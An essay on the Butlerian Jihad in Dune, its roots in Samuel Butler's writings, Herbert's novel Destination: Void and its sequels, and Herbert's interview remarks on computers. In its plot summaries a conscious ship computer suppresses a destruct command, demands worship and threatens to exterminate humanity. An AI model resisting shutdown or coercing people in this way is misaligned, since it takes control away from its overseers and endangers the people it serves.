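# Frank Herbert's Butlerian Jihad and its use in arguments about AI

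## From Samuel Butler to Dune, 1863 to 1965

The Butlerian Jihad is a war in the fictional history behind *Dune* (1965), a science fiction novel by the American writer Frank Herbert. Some ten thousand years before the novel opens, people rose against their computers and robots, destroyed them, and left a rule in their scripture: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." Herbert never narrates the war, and the 1965 text covers it only in one short conversation, a passage in an appendix and a handful of glossary entries. Still, the Jihad is why the novel's empire has starships but no computers.

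People arguing about artificial intelligence cite the Jihad because it describes a civilisation that had thinking machines and decided to do without them, and because it includes a one-sentence law. Parker Settecase (2024) gives a fairly typical answer in *Do We Need Our Own Butlerian Jihad?*, which is that we kind of do, against the programs that generate text and images. Whether Herbert's novel supports this use depends on what he put in it, and partly on where he got the idea.

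### Frank Herbert

Herbert (1920–1986) was a newspaperman for most of his working life. According to *Herbert, Frank Patrick (1920-1986)*, an entry in HistoryLink, an online encyclopedia of Washington State, his newspaper jobs ranged from the *Tacoma Ledger* to the *San Francisco Examiner*, and he also worked on the campaigns of three losing Republican candidates. In 1957, for an article he never finished, he chartered a small plane to look at the coast near Florence, Oregon, where the federal government was planting grass to stop sand dunes from burying a highway. He kept collecting notes on deserts, religions and Arab culture, and later said he had read more than 200 books as background for the novel. The magazine *Analog* began to serialise the story in December 1963. More than twenty book publishers turned it down before Chilton, a firm better known for car repair manuals, published it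 in 1965. By the time Herbert died, the six *Dune* novels had sold more than 12 million copies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Frank Herbert, Author of ‘Dune’ Series, Dies*.

Herbert started from a suspicion of leaders. In *Frank Herbert*, Tim O'Reilly quotes him as saying, "I had this idea that superheros were disastrous for humans." The hero of *Dune*, Paul Atreides, is a duke's son who becomes the messiah of a desert people, and Herbert deliberately makes him admirable so that readers catch themselves following him. O'Reilly describes the novel's feudalism in similar terms, as a system in which some men lead and the rest give up the responsibility of deciding for themselves. Herbert also distrusted planned futures. O'Reilly takes *Dune* to be a reply to Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* trilogy, in which scientists forecast the decline of a galactic empire and try to manage it, assuming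 that science can give humanity a "surprise-free future".

In February 1969 Herbert discussed *Dune* with Willis McNelly, an English professor, in *Frank Herbert 1969 Willis E. McNelly DUNE Tape Interview*. Neither man mentioned the Jihad. Herbert came closest when he described what he called the basic fallacy in science, the idea that we can invent anything we imagine and that "having invented it, we must use it". The remark fits the Jihad well, since the people of *Dune* had invented thinking machines and then stopped using them.

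### Samuel Butler's war on machines

A century earlier, Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand, had proposed something much more drastic. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed on 13 June 1863 under the name Cellarius, applied Charles Darwin's new theory of evolution to machinery.

Butler argues that machines, from the lever to the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern*, have evolved far faster than any plant or animal and amount to a new kingdom of life. Usefulness to people plays the role for machines that natural selection plays for animals, because people keep and improve the useful ones and the others die out. Butler even finds rudimentary organs in some machines, useless parts that show their descent from an older type. He then asks what will succeed humanity as the dominant creature. *Past Visions of Artificial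 Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) quotes his answer that we "are ourselves creating our own successors". He expects people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

Butler then writes, almost cosily, that the machines will treat us well because they will need us to feed them, mend them and deliver their young. But he says we also depend on them, and increasingly so, since "more men are daily bound down as slaves to tend them". He thinks it is only a matter of time before machines hold the real supremacy. He therefore concludes that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed against them", with no exceptions, and that humanity should go back to its primeval condition. He ends by arguing that anyone who objects that this is impossible has proved that the servitude has already begun.

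Two years later, Butler argued the opposite side in a letter to the same newspaper. According to Taylor and Dorin, that letter presents machines as extensions of the human body that help people to develop, rather than as a rival species.

Butler put both views into his novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a traveller finds a hidden country where watches are contraband. The inhabitants once had more advanced machinery than Victorian England, but a professor persuaded them to get rid of it by writing "The Book of the Machines", which fills three chapters of the novel. The professor fears the speed at which machines are changing, rather than any machine that already exists. He argues that machines show little sign of consciousness now, but the same was once true of the ancestors of animals. He also argues that machines thrive by preying on people's preference for material comfort, which gives each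 owner a good reason to keep improving them.

The Erewhonians destroyed every invention of the previous 271 years. They settled on that figure after years of wrangling over a type of mangle (a laundry press) popular with washerwomen, which was just recent enough to be destroyed. Civil war between machinists and anti-machinists followed and nearly ruined the country. The cut-off is an absurd rule, but it has the practical merit that people can apply it without deciding what a mind is.

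The mangle suggests how much Butler was joking, but it is hard to tell what he was mocking. Some reviewers thought he was ridiculing Darwin. Butler denied this in the preface to the second edition, professed deep admiration for Darwin, and called the chapters an example of the "specious misuse of analogy", aimed at a different book that he declined to name. The novel also gives the professor an opponent, who argues that machines are only extra limbs. Readers who conclude that Butler wanted the machines destroyed are attributing one character's view to him, though he seems to have enjoyed leaving that reading possible.

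### Where the name came from

Settecase states as fact that Herbert named the Jihad in homage to *Erewhon*, a link critics have often made, but cites no statement by Herbert. The 1965 novel doesn't explain the name either, and the characters named Butler who lead the revolt come from later books by other writers.

The evidence that Herbert drew on Samuel Butler is circumstantial but good. *Erewhon* and *Dune* both describe a war over machines in the distant past and a taboo that has outlived it. This similarity would prove little by itself, because the theme was common in science fiction by the 1960s. Taylor and Dorin trace it through E. M. Forster, who acknowledged Butler's influence, to the American magazines of the 1930s. One of their examples is "The Machine" (1935), in which people let a machine provide for them, lose the ability to look after themselves and begin to treat it as a god,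 until it leaves for their own good. Its author, John W. Campbell, later bought *Dune* as editor of *Analog*. Herbert could have picked up the whole idea without reading *Erewhon*, but the name "Butlerian" is hard to explain without Samuel Butler.

*Rage against the machine* (2014), a post on a personal blog, gives a rival account in which Herbert took the name from a friend, Frank Butler, a lawyer who as a student had helped to stop a freeway through Seattle. The post ends by warning that its sourcing is thin, and the dates make its story unlikely. Crosscut's *Concrete dragons* (2013), a local history of the freeway fight, places both men at a training weekend for activists in the spring of 1970, where Butler remembered Herbert pressing every student he met to buy *Dune*. Butler was 65 in 2013, so he was 15 or 16 when *Analog* began the *Dune* serial, and Herbert was then living in San Francisco.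 The freeway campaign can't have inspired a name that was already in print. The two could have met earlier, but neither account suggests that they did.

The word "jihad" is easier to trace. Herbert had been reading T. E. Lawrence and studying how desert religions begin, and the novel also uses "jihad" for the holy war that Paul foresees his followers waging.

### What the 1965 novel contains

The Jihad comes up in the opening scene of *Dune*. Gaius Helen Mohiam is a Reverend Mother, or senior member, of the Bene Gesserit, a sisterhood that trains mind and body and secretly steers politics. She has just tested the fifteen-year-old Paul by holding a poisoned needle to his neck while his hand burned, to find out whether he could master his reflexes and so count as human. She then tells him that men once "turned their thinking over to machines" in the hope of being free, but "that only permitted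 other men with machines to enslave them".

Those two sentences contain two complaints. The first, that people gave up their own judgment, is the basis of what can be called the dependence reading of the Jihad. The second, that the people who owned the machines used them to rule, is the basis of the domination reading. In her version, dependence leads to domination. She doesn't mention machines seizing power for themselves, which is the machine-revolt reading.

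Paul answers with the commandment, and she corrects its wording. She then asks about the Mentat in his father's service, a man trained to do a computer's work, and says the Great Revolt, another name for the Jihad, "took away a crutch". It "forced human minds to develop", and people founded schools to train them.

According to an appendix on religion, humanity had been travelling through space for about eleven thousand years when the Jihad came, so Herbert did not set it in the near future. He describes "two generations of chaos" in which the masses overthrew "the god of machine-logic" and raised a new principle, "Man may not be replaced." The killing he mentions there, of billions of people, was done by the followers of religious leaders. Those leaders began to meet after the Jihad, and their meetings produced the Orange Catholic Bible, the merged scripture that contains the commandment.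 *Dune notes*, a fan's commentary on the series, fairly points out that a ban on replacing people would be an odd response to machines that had been trying to kill them.

In the glossary Herbert defines the Jihad as "the crusade against computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots", begun in 201 B.G. (before the Guild, the shipping monopoly from which the empire counts its years) and finished in 108 B.G. That is 93 years, which is long for two generations. He calls the commandment the Jihad's chief one, but in another entry he gives the supreme commandment of the Orange Catholic Bible as "Thou shalt not disfigure the soul". In a third he writes that two planets, Ix and Richese, escaped the worst of the Jihad and still excel at machinery, so the purge was incomplete even in his first telling.

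The phrase "conscious robots" is the only hint in *Dune* that some of the machines had inner lives. Herbert was soon writing *Destination: Void*, a novel about people trying to build a conscious machine.

### Three wordings of one commandment

Paul quotes the rule as forbidding a machine in the likeness of "a man's mind", while the glossary has "a human mind". The Reverend Mother thinks it should have been "Thou shalt not make a machine to counterfeit a human mind." Read as law, the three versions would forbid different things, though Herbert may simply have been varying his wording.

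| Wording | Calculator | Chess program | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness of "a man's mind" | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden if it copies a particular person; otherwise arguable |
| Likeness of "a human mind" | Allowed, unless doing one mental task counts as likeness | The same | Probably forbidden |
| "Counterfeit a human mind" | Allowed | Allowed, unless it passes for a human player | Forbidden if it passes for a person |

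The commandment is ambiguous mainly because of the word "likeness". The word echoes the Bible, where the Ten Commandments forbid making a likeness of anything in heaven or on earth, and it leaves open what has to be alike. If it is the inner workings, the commandment allows a calculator, and also a chess program that searches through millions of positions as no human player could. It might allow a chatbot too, depending on how the chatbot works inside. If it is the output, a chatbot is the clearest violation, because it answers in sentences as a person would. If any single piece of mental work is enough, the commandment bans calculators as well. This last reading is the strictest and may be closest to how the empire lives, since people there train for years to do sums. But the glossary lists "computers" among the crusade's targets, so the fighters may well have destroyed more than their commandment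 forbids.

In the English of 1965, "a man's mind" normally meant any human mind. Limiting the phrase to copies of one individual, such as a chatbot built to talk like someone's dead father, would be a very literal reading.

The Reverend Mother's version makes it an offence to pass a machine off as a mind, whether or not the machine has one. The harm is like that of a counterfeit coin, which people accept as real. Her rule would allow a chess program to play openly as a program, but not to enter a tournament under a person's name. It also leaves a gap that the official rule may not, because it would permit a machine that really did think, so long as nobody presented it as human.

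Herbert doesn't define the boundary any further, but the empire's small machines suggest that by custom it lies somewhere around judgment. Nobody objects to the poison snooper, a device that tests food for toxins. The hunter-seeker, a flying needle used to attack Paul in his bedroom, needs a human operator hidden nearby to steer it.

### What replaced the computers

Mentats, people trained from childhood to absorb masses of data and reason from it, took over calculation and analysis. The great families employ them as advisers and planners of assassinations. The pilots of the Spacing Guild took over navigation. They use melange, a drug found only on the desert planet Arrakis, to see a short way into the future and pick a safe course. The Reverend Mother names the Guild and her own order, the Bene Gesserit, as the chief survivors of the schools founded after the revolt. She believes the Guild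 teaches almost pure mathematics. She says the Bene Gesserit has another function, and Paul immediately guesses that it is politics.

Much of the plot depends on these substitutions. If computers could guide ships, melange would be a luxury. Because they can't, whoever controls Arrakis controls all travel between the stars, and Paul wins the throne by threatening to destroy the supply of melange. Mentats can be deceived and captured. Thufir Hawat, the Mentat who serves Paul's father, believes false evidence that Paul's mother is a traitor, and later works for the enemy. Herbert told McNelly that he chose a feudal order because "I wanted the lines of power to be clear", and without computers that power depends on people who can be bribed, frightened or misled.

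It is doubtful that the Jihad set anyone free. The empire has a rigid caste system, and its noble houses keep human computers on staff. The Bene Gesserit has spent generations pairing men and women by bloodline to produce a man with the powers it wants. When McNelly asked why the order wanted such a man, Herbert answered that "the name of the game is power". The sisters hoped for a ruler they could control. Paul is a product of that programme, and the woman who warns him about men with machines works for it and has come to assess him.

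## Herbert's novels about building a conscious machine, 1965 to 1988

In August 1965, the 
year *Dune* came out as a book, Herbert also published "Do I Wake or Dream?" in the magazine *Galaxy*. Its characters build a conscious machine, which the commandment in *Dune* forbids. Herbert expanded the story into a novel, *Destination: Void*, which Telltale Books, an online catalogue, dates to June 1966. According to the review site Fantasy Literature, he revised and partly rewrote the novel in 1978, before starting three sequels with the poet Bill Ransom. The 1978 text adds quotations from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* at the start of chapters and some of the mathematics behind the dialogue. In every version, a starship's crew must turn its computer into a conscious mind or abandon their voyage.

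Herbert wrote it because *Dune* had drained him and he wanted a break before writing the sequels. In *Rogue Gods*, a chapter of his book on Herbert, O'Reilly (1981) quotes Herbert calling the three short novels that followed *Dune* "kind of a psychological R and R period".

### A ship designed to fail

The starship *Earthling* leaves the Moon for the star Tau Ceti with about three thousand colonists frozen in tanks and a waking crew of six. A human brain runs the ship. The project's directors took it from a dying infant and wired it to the ship's sensors and motors, so that the ship is in effect its body. They call it an Organic Mental Core, and one of the crew reflects that the name makes it easier to forget what it used to be. The *Earthling* carries three of these brains. Two go catatonic, and the last goes mad and kills three of the crew. The novel opens just after the engineer John Bickel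 has cut its feeding tube.

That leaves Bickel, Timberlake and Flattery. Timberlake is a life-systems engineer who could not bring himself to kill the brain, and Flattery is a psychiatrist-chaplain. They thaw out a doctor, Prudence Weygand, to share the work of steering by hand, which is exhausting because the ship is moving too fast for human reactions. They could either slow down, seal the ship as a self-sustaining habitat and let their descendants arrive, or keep going and build a conscious computer to replace the brains. The planned voyage is 20 years long according to O'Reilly and 200 in the Baen text, perhaps because Herbert changed the number when he revised the book.

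Most of this turns out to be a trick. Tau Ceti has no habitable planet, and Flattery is the only one aboard who knows. Everyone on the ship is a clone, raised on the Moon by mechanical nursemaids, and the project's directors treat them as expendable. Six earlier ships have vanished. The directors programmed the breakdowns because, in an earlier project, their experts kept wandering off the subject of consciousness as if they did not want to face it. They think people will concentrate if they are about to die. "The motivator is frustration," says Morgan Hempstead, the head of the project. The directors have also planted a compulsion in Bickel so that he can't consider turning back.

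### How Bickel builds a mind

Bickel begins by declining to define consciousness. "We may never define it," he tells the others. "But that doesn't mean we can't reproduce it." He suspects it is a relationship between things, so looking for one special component would waste time. In a later chapter of the Baen Books text, his crewmates theorise while he is supposedly asleep. They suggest that consciousness balances the energy of incoming nerve impulses, roughly as the inner ear keeps a body upright. Next they decide that it needs a goal, and then that it is a bridge made of symbols. When they get to Zen, Bickel shouts over the intercom to ask how any of this will help them build a single circuit. He adds that he asked the people on the Moon for a definition only to keep them busy.

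Herbert may have sympathised, since he remarked in a January 1977 interview that nobody had ever really defined consciousness and that he hoped nobody would (MacKenzie 1977, *Second Interview*). But Bickel's shortcut leaves him no way of checking whether he has copied everything that matters, and he worries about this more as the work goes on.

Bickel's first technical difficulty is what he calls infinite design. A conventional program needs an instruction for every situation it may meet. A ship in deep space will meet dangers that nobody has foreseen, so the list of instructions would never end. Bickel concludes that the ship needs a mind that can choose freely and make judgments from too little data.

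This step is weak, though the whole project depends on it. *Herbert's Wake* (2020), a blog post about the magazine version, points out that a household thermostat keeps a room steady without a mouse's brain inside it. A thermostat corrects for an open window without any instruction about windows, so merely balancing a ship's systems doesn't require awareness. The example doesn't settle the harder case, an emergency of a completely new kind. Even there, Bickel has shown only that the computer must generalise, which a machine might do without being aware of anything.

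Bickel builds a separate device, which he names the Ox, for his experiments. He thinks it can draw data from the main computer through a one-way gate, so that a failed test can't spread to the ship's controls. But the directors left some connections off the wiring diagrams, and everything he does to the Ox goes straight into the computer. His work scrambles the addresses of all the computer's stored data, and from then on the crew can reach the computer only through the Ox.

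He then adds circuits that cancel some instructions at random and let others through. This would make an ordinary computer produce garbage, but the *Earthling* has a radio module that already handles garbled data. It receives 500 copies of every message from the Moon, compares them with one another and with acceptable English, and puts out a composite. Bickel joins the two systems, so the computer has to assemble a steady picture from data that keeps dropping out. He and Weygand think people do much the same, since our senses report in bursts but we experience a flow. Weygand later decides that the machine's consciousness is in the radio module, which handles symbols, and that the Ox only gives it a body. O'Reilly traces the name to the "Ten Bulls" of the Chinese Zen master Kakuan, in which, on one interpretation, the ox is the body and its rider is consciousness.

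Bickel also lets the computer raise and lower its own thresholds for incoming data, which gives it something like attention. He copies the rhythms of human brain waves into its timing, although nobody aboard knows for certain what those rhythms do. He tries to give it guilt by setting it to search for information about death and leaving it free to kill an animal embryo in the tanks to fill the gaps.

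Bickel still doesn't know what he might have left out, so he tries a method that doesn't require him to know. He treats his own brain as a black box, a system that nobody can take apart and examine. The computer, which he has built to be about as complex, is the white box. He links the two and feeds both the same bursts of electrical noise, so that the brain's pattern of activity will transfer to the machine. The experience nearly overwhelms him. The computer says, "The universe has no center," and shuts itself off. Bickel thinks he has forced total awareness on it with no rest, which is what destroyed the brains. Timberlake thinks it has no sense of being anyone in particular.

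While the others argue over whether to switch the computer back on, Flattery decides it is too dangerous to exist and presses a hidden destruct button. A capsule carrying the crew's research leaves for Earth, and the ship has ten minutes left. Then the computer wakes up and suppresses the command. "It could die. And this was what had given it life," Herbert writes. Death also solves the problem of infinite design, because a being that will die can't consider everything and so has to care about some things more than others. O'Reilly connects this to the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, whom Herbert had studied and who described man as the being who knows he will die.

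### Science and invention in the design

The black box step has one of the better scientific precedents in the story, although it sounds like the most fanciful part. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, had described how to make a known circuit imitate an unknown one by feeding both the same random noise and comparing their outputs. *Herbert's Wake* recognises Wiener's influence on the story, and notes that researchers such as Dennis Gabor had built analogue pattern-learning devices in the 1950s. But it unfairly dismisses Herbert's "shot-effect bursts" as mumbo-jumbo. The shot effect is a real kind of electrical noise, and Wiener proposed using it for this purpose. Herbert's invention was to apply the method to an entire person, which goes far beyond matching how a circuit responds to a signal.

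Feedback and duplicate messages were ordinary engineering. The brain rhythms were real too, and scientists could record them through the scalp. Bormgans (2019), in a review of *Destination: Void*, dates the first human recording to 1924 and notes that more precise methods came only after the novel, with magnetic measurements in 1968 and the first body scanners in the early 1970s. Herbert was using about the best tool available, but scalp recordings blur together the activity of huge numbers of cells, and Bickel couldn't have learned from them how to wire anything.

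The rest is made up. The ship's circuits use "pseudoneuron fiber", a fictional material with whatever properties the plot requires, and Herbert doesn't explain how the threat of death would make a machine conscious. Bormgans finds some merit in the technical passages but notes that nobody has ever tried to use the book as a manual.

### The safeguards

The directors fear the machine they have ordered, because earlier artificial minds turned violent and killed people, and nobody knew why. So they moved the work into deep space, where a disaster would hurt only clones. This precaution fails as soon as the machine becomes conscious, because distance could contain it only if it traveled no better than its makers, and it instantly carries everyone to Tau Ceti.

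Using an expendable crew protects the people on the Moon in a narrow sense, since nobody there comes to harm in the novel. In the first chapter of the sequel, Flattery recalls his orders in case the crew voted for the slow route. He was to reveal that the destination was empty and stand ready to blow up the ship. He also remembers that the crew were supposed to die after sending their data home, "win, lose or draw". But the directors had given the crew compulsions and lied to them, and one crew member became the model for the machine's mind.

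The one-way gate was Bickel's precaution, but the directors had sabotaged it in advance because they wanted no half-measures. Although they were the people most afraid of a rogue mind, they had removed the only means of testing one in isolation. Flattery, their last resort, presses the button only after Bickel has copied himself into the computer, and the command that was supposed to end the work completes it instead.

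The destruct button tells us very little about real safeguards, because Herbert simply decided that a death threat would wake the machine. The gate is more instructive. It fails because the people in charge wanted a result more than they wanted containment, which is an ordinary reason for a safeguard to fail.

### Why the machine wants worship

When the ship arrives, Flattery confesses that there is no planet to settle. The computer contradicts him, because it has made one, an idealised Earth. The novel ends with the computer telling the crew that it is waking the colonists and that they must all make a decision together: "You must decide how you will worship Me."

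O'Reilly thinks the machine got this from the crew, who wanted a guardian and built one that expected to be treated as one. Bickel's transfer in effect made him the computer's unconscious, including his wish for something to protect him. Bickel notices that the crew's worst fears began when the last brain died, leaving no other mind between them and the unknown. The computer also picked up Flattery's anguished prayer through monitoring equipment he had trained on the others. O'Reilly's best evidence is Bickel's warning to Flattery: "Whatever religion is to you, that's what it'd be to the Ox."

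The sequel offers another explanation. Flattery remembers a crewmate warning, before they switched the machine on, that a being beyond some threshold of consciousness takes on the attributes of God. In that case the builders' psychology hardly matters, because any sufficiently large mind would have taken on the same attributes. O'Reilly's account implies that a different crew might have made a different machine. Herbert leaves room for both explanations, but O'Reilly's fits the plot of the first novel better, since Herbert takes such care to show what went into the computer.

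Herbert is just as careful not to say whether the crew should have gone on. The ship is travelling faster than its crew can manage, and O'Reilly thinks their choice represents a wider one between simplifying life by turning away from technology and trusting that people can solve any problem they create. The crew push on because their training makes turning back repugnant, but that doesn't make their decision right. O'Reilly thinks Herbert expected pushing on to bring life-threatening risks and perhaps destruction, but also saw a retreat into a closed society as a way of going to sleep. The crew of the *Earthling* develop their minds by trying to build a conscious machine, whereas people in *Dune* developed theirs because they lost their machines. Each crew member in turn reaches a heightened awareness, until they could have flown the ship by hand, but by then they have made something far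 beyond them.

O'Reilly admires the ideas more than the book. He finds only the skeleton of a plot and a "mechanical sameness" in the crew. In his view, some of them speak mainly to break up Bickel's train of thought, so that readers won't notice they are reading a treatise, and Weygand's research into psychedelic drugs seems to have been included on a whim. He allows that the flat characters may be deliberate, because the crew come to see their earlier selves as programmed zombies, but he doesn't think the approach works. Other critics were harsher. *Herbert's Wake* quotes Judith Merril, who in 1967 called much of the book "unreadable", and Charles N. Brown, who found the revised version "dull and talky".

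### Ship in the sequels

In *The Jesus Incident* (1979), set generations later, people call the computer Ship and have turned its demand for worship into a dogma, spelling the word "WorShip". They pray to Ship, fear it, and ask it for things. O'Reilly explains in another chapter, *Transcending the Human*, that Ship has replayed human history over and over with slight variations, hoping that people would work out what its demand meant. They never have, and Ship, tired of repeating the process, puts a selected group on a poisonous planet called Pandora for a last attempt. If they fail, it will "break the recording" and destroy humanity.

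Ship sends a woman named Hali Ekel back to watch the crucifixion of Jesus. She realises that the crowd is silent because it is waiting for a miracle, and that these people are torturing a man so that a god will step in and stop them. Ship's chaplain, Morgan Oakes, is a clone of the director who launched the *Earthling*, and he uses both belief and disbelief to get power. Kerro, a poet, does best. He and Ship talk more or less as equals, and he neither begs it for anything nor fights it.

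The settlers try to conquer Pandora and lose. They have to start adapting to the planet before the poet explains that Ship had always wanted people to "find our own humanity and live up to it". They had been wrong to think it wanted worship in the usual sense. Ship can then stop being a god, which is what it most wants, and it leaves with the words "Surprise me, Holy Void!" Ship is bored because it understands everything around it, and O'Reilly compares it to Paul Atreides, who feels trapped by his own foresight.

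This account of the demand is much kinder than the first novel suggests, and it came thirteen years later, with a co-author. It is also hard to reconcile with the threat, because Ship wants people to stop depending on it but will kill them all if they don't. O'Reilly doesn't raise this objection, but he finds the story contrived and the rescue by contact with an alien species, the planet's intelligent kelp, too convenient.

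Ship does not return in the last two books. *The Lazarus Effect* (1983) is set generations later on a Pandora that is now almost entirely ocean, where people still swear by Ship but have to settle their own quarrels. In *The Ascension Factor* (1988), published two years after Herbert's death, a human dictator, another clone of Flattery, rules the planet.

### Machine minds without a ban

Herbert never joined the Pandora novels to the *Dune* series, and they have no Jihad, though *Herbert's Wake* suggests that a computer demanding worship could serve as the backstory to *Dune*. In *Dune* the thinking machines are long gone, and readers hear about them only from the heirs of the people who destroyed them. The Pandora novels are useful because in *Destination: Void* Herbert had to decide what such a mind would be like. He made it lonely and frightening but not malicious, and during the transfer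 he lets the reader feel its senses through Bickel.

Herbert also made people responsible for most of the cruelty. The directors breed clones to die and lie to them about why, and Oakes and the later dictator do their harm without needing a thinking machine. That is close to the domination reading of the Jihad. The novels support the dependence reading even more, since the crew's invention goes wrong because they wish for a protector. They support the machine-revolt reading less, though the earlier artificial minds did kill their makers, and Ship does threaten to end the human race.

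None of this is an argument for destroying computers. Herbert told Paul Turner in *Vertex Interviews Frank Herbert* (1973) that "absolute control is a hang up of Western culture", and the directors of the *Earthling* are obsessed with such control. When Turner asked at the end of the interview whether he had anything to say to young readers, Herbert warned them against scapegoats. "Technology is not a thing out there to be destroyed," he said, and he asked how far back they would cut it, and whether they would stop at hand saws and hand axes. Butler's Erewhonians had faced the same problem, arguing for years over whether to get rid of a mangle.

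## What Herbert meant, and how the prequels changed it, 1969 to 2007

Herbert mentioned the Jihad repeatedly in his five sequels to *Dune*, usually in a sentence or two and always through someone looking back on it. Readers have had to work out whether the war was about people ruling others through machines (the domination reading), people giving up their own judgment (dependence) or machines seizing power (machine revolt).

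The domination reading relies heavily on the Reverend Mother's remark in *Dune* about "men with machines", which needs other support because she isn't neutral. Her order, the Bene Gesserit, depends on training advisers for the powerful, so it does well in a world without computers. In The Augustry's *Frank Herbert Waldenbooks Tape Interview (with David Lynch)*, recorded shortly before the 1984 film of *Dune* came out, Herbert says that organisations work, mostly unconsciously, "to maintain those conditions which require their services". He wasn't talking about the Bene Gesserit, but the description fits them.

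### The sequels of 1969 and 1976

In *Dune Messiah* (1969) the same Reverend Mother applies the Jihad to artificial insemination, which has nothing to do with computers. Paul, now emperor, offers her order his sperm, and she is appalled. She thinks of the lessons of the Jihad and concludes that nobody may imply "that men might be bred on the level of animals". *Dune notes* takes the passage as evidence that the Jihad defended human dignity rather than human lives, which seems right. Her objection is somewhat hypocritical, though, since the Bene Gesserit has been breeding people for generations.

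The novel also has a fencing machine, about the nearest thing to a working robot in the series. Herbert writes, "Once, they'd been guided by an artificial intelligence." *Dune notes* takes "they" to mean the human race, guided by its machines rather than herded into camps. The sentence makes more sense if "they" are the fencing machines, but then we learn very little from it about how people lived before the Jihad. Herbert's mention of the "aristocratic vice" that still clings to such things is more useful, because it suggests that these machines had belonged to the rich.

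*Children of Dune* (1976) describes the war more directly. Paul's son, Leto II, carries his ancestors' memories, and in one of them he hears a preacher speak about the Jihad. "Humans must set their own guidelines," the preacher says. He calls the Jihad a "dump program" for getting rid of "the things which destroy us as humans". Herbert adds that the man used to service computers, which explains the jargon. No participant in the war explains it more fully in Herbert's novels, and the preacher complains of dependence on machines without mentioning that they killed or enslaved anybody.

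Paul's sister Alia has ancestral memories too. She has stopped trusting her husband, the Mentat Duncan Idaho, and longs for a "compliant machine" to do his work. "You could never distrust a machine," she thinks. *Dune notes* uses this passage in a ten-step argument. Alia remembers the Jihad, so she could not believe that machines are trustworthy if one had enslaved humanity and nearly destroyed it. The argument is decent, but it assumes that Alia is thinking clearly. By this point a dead ancestor's personality is taking over her mind, and Herbert may have meant the wish as a symptom. She might also want an obedient machine because the old ones had disobeyed.

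### What Herbert said himself

Herbert said little about the Jihad in public. The Augustry's *Frank Herbert and Proto-complexity* lists more than thirty of his interviews, speeches and essays from 1969 on, but he much preferred to talk about leaders, ecology and bureaucracy. The exceptions deserve close reading because in them Herbert speaks for himself rather than through a character.

In January 1977 MacKenzie asked Herbert about modern-day jihads and what lay ahead, and Herbert soon turned to computers. He expected them to influence society more over the next 35 years than fire had. Simulation bothered him because, he reasoned, anyone who could model a segment of society could refine the model to smaller and smaller pieces. They could predict the energy demand of Seattle, then of one district, then of Pete MacKenzie, and eventually work out how to talk MacKenzie into buying something.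 Herbert didn't think this was all bad, and he expected people to "grow calluses", as they had with television commercials. He was also planning to have a computer run his own furnace and vents, since computers were "beautiful for idiot work".

Herbert's fullest explanation is in The Augustry's *Frank Herbert Fullerton Archival Audio*, a fan's transcript of tapes dated 1980. Willis McNelly was compiling an encyclopedia of the *Dune* universe and went through it topic by topic with him. Herbert told McNelly that the Jihad arises out of "the mythology of computers", the belief that they can think and become almost human. He said machines tend to condition the people who use them to treat other people as machines. Eventually this becomes so abrasive that the whole society turns on the computer, which it holds responsible. "Of course they're hanging an innocent man," Herbert said, because no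 computer can think.

McNelly asked what had set off the Jihad. Herbert had imagined "great war machines" that killed people automatically, and machines that simulated masses of people and predicted their behaviour, which was the worry he had raised with MacKenzie. He described all of these as ways to manoeuvre people or replace them. Herbert thought resentment of such machines could start small and then flatten everything, and he pointed to Iran, which had just had its revolution. He agreed when McNelly compared the Jihad to machine-breaking in nineteenth-century Britain, "but on an enormous scale".

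This is the best available evidence of what Herbert meant, and it doesn't quite match any of the three readings. It is closest to the domination reading, since people are doing the manoeuvring, but Herbert starts from a habit of mind that ordinary users can pick up as easily as rulers can. His account counts against the machine-revolt reading because his machines have no purposes of their own. It also corrects *Dune notes*, which contrasts the machines of the Jihad with machines that killed people, since some of Herbert's machines did kill people, presumably for whoever had built them.

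The "conscious robots" in the glossary of *Dune* are harder to reconcile with this, since the phrase suggests that some of the machines had wills of their own. Herbert may have changed his mind in fifteen years, or he may have written the glossary from the empire's point of view, recording what the crusaders believed. By 1980 he was hazy about the details. When McNelly asked how long the Jihad had lasted, Herbert said he hadn't thought about it, although the glossary gives exact years. He also said that the Bene Gesserit began "far before" the Jihad, whereas the Reverend Mother presents its schools as a result of the revolt, though the order may be older than its schools.

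Herbert argued that computers can't think because they deal in discrete bits, like the frames of a film, while human thought is an unbroken flow. This isn't a strong argument, since small enough steps can approximate a smooth curve as closely as anyone likes, and nerve cells also fire in separate pulses. But he seems to have believed it. In a speech on the same tapes he says that computers will probably never think, "at least not the way we do", but adds that he may use the device for a story, as he had already done in *Destination: Void*. The remark is a good reason not to treat the machines in his fiction as forecasts.

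### The home computer guide

Herbert also used the speech to promote *Without me you're nothing* (Herbert and Barnard, 1980), a guide to home computers for people who had never used one. His co-author, Max Barnard, was a programmer with fifteen years' experience who had designed Herbert's own system. The library record gives 1980, and Herbert told his audience that the book would be out that fall. Author Wars, an online catalogue, gives 1981 for what is evidently the same hardcover, with the same ISBN, and takes the price from the June 1981 issue of the trade magazine *Locus*. The most likely explanation is that the book was copyrighted in 1980 but reached shops late.

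The guide covers hardware, software and programming without being tied to one brand of computer. According to Apple II Bits' *Without Me You're Nothing*, it replaces "input", "output", "CPU" and "memory" with "information", "action", "switching" and "storage", with the advice, "Use the funny words if you must." Herbert claimed he could teach the book's programming method to a five-year-old in about an hour and to an adult in two. Ansible's *The Home Computer Handbook*, which reviews the book under another title, suggests reading to the middle of page 131, buying a computer, and then continuing with the next paragraph, which explains how to unwrap it.

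Herbert and Barnard are scathing about the idea that computer intelligence will one day defeat human intelligence. In the extracts in *Dune notes*, they call such talk probably the biggest barrier to the useful development of personal computers, and write, "That makes good science fiction drama, but it ain't gonna happen." They also object to the name "electronic brains". About thirty pages later, they raise a concern of their own. Our tools are not at fault, they argue, but people should question how they use them and "the power structures that have grown up around such systems".

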